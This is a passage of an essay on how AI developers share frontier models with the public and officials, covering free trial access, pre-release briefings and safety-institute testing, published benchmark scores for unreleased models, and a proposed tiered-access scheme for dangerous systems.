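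Giving more people access to reasoning models is expensive because reasoning takes more computing power. After GPT-5's launch, OpenAI at first reduced how much subscribers could use the model, which Altman attributed to the growth in reasoning. A company could instead offer everyone a few free requests a week on its best model and suggest something hard to try. That would cost much less than unlimited use and would show people more of what the model can do than an automatic switch they don't notice. Wider access also makes misuse easier, and new attention can speed up the race between companies, as it did in 2022.

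### Showing models to officials first

A private demonstration could give officials time to prepare for a model before its launch, without giving access to anyone who might abuse it. Showing the model to a few dozen well-chosen people may help more with preparation than releasing it to a million casual users. But the developer picks the examples, so officials who see only a polished demonstration learn what the company wants them to, and the company may also be lobbying them about regulation.

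Altman showed GPT-4 to several members of Congress in January 2023, two months before its release. Unsurprisingly, no law followed in those two months. In 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes went further and tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude themselves before release. Their reports covered what the models could do, so we can't tell from them whether any ministry prepared differently as a result. Such testing is still better than a demonstration, because the officials choose the questions.

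In 2026, AI companies privately warned officials about weaknesses in cryptography. This let the officials act early, but they confused the public because they couldn't explain the danger. Such briefings work best if officials can also say something useful in public.

### Publishing results without the model

A developer can publish test scores for a model that it isn't ready to release. OpenAI did this in December 2024 with o3, a reasoning model that the public couldn't use until April 2025. Epoch AI lists the best score on FrontierMath as 2% before o3 and 24% after it. Forecasters who knew about that jump had a much better basis for predicting 2025, which may partly explain why their median forecast was so accurate.

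But outsiders had to take the score on trust. The version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. The tests used different settings and a different version of the model, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI made up its result, but it shows that readers can conclude little from a score when they can't test the model themselves. Giving an independent tester early access would remove much of this problem.

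Test scores also mean little to most people. A headteacher who reads that a model's score on an unfamiliar test rose from 2% to 24% learns nothing about how the model might affect homework. Examples of a model's work, such as a solved problem or a repaired program, are easier to understand, but a developer can show the best one and leave out the failures.

### Restricting dangerous models

Letting everyone try some capabilities is dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes restricting access more tightly as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more able to do harm. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the strongest, with every use recorded. Independent bodies would decide which tier a system belongs to.

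Much of Toh and Jain's argument concerns models that people can download. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't monitor or withdraw the copies. Toh and Jain also cite researchers who removed a model's safety training for less than $200. These are strong reasons not to let everyone download a dangerous model, but weaker reasons to keep the public off a hosted page, where the company can block particular uses and close accounts.

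The proposal would also make the situation Mollick described official policy. Most people would learn about AI from models kept weak on purpose, while a small group worked with much stronger ones. Toh and Jain say that learners don't need the most capable model to understand how AI works or how to judge its output. That is true for many lessons, but people can't learn from weaker models how fast the strongest systems are improving. The scheme would need to inform the public some other way, such as through regular reports from the vetted users.

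Developers have restricted models before, though nobody has tested a scheme like this one as a whole. When GPT-2's staged release ended in November 2019, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, either because the caution worked or because the model was never very dangerous. Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview kept most people from trying the model, but specialists could still check one of the attacks on cryptography it had found.
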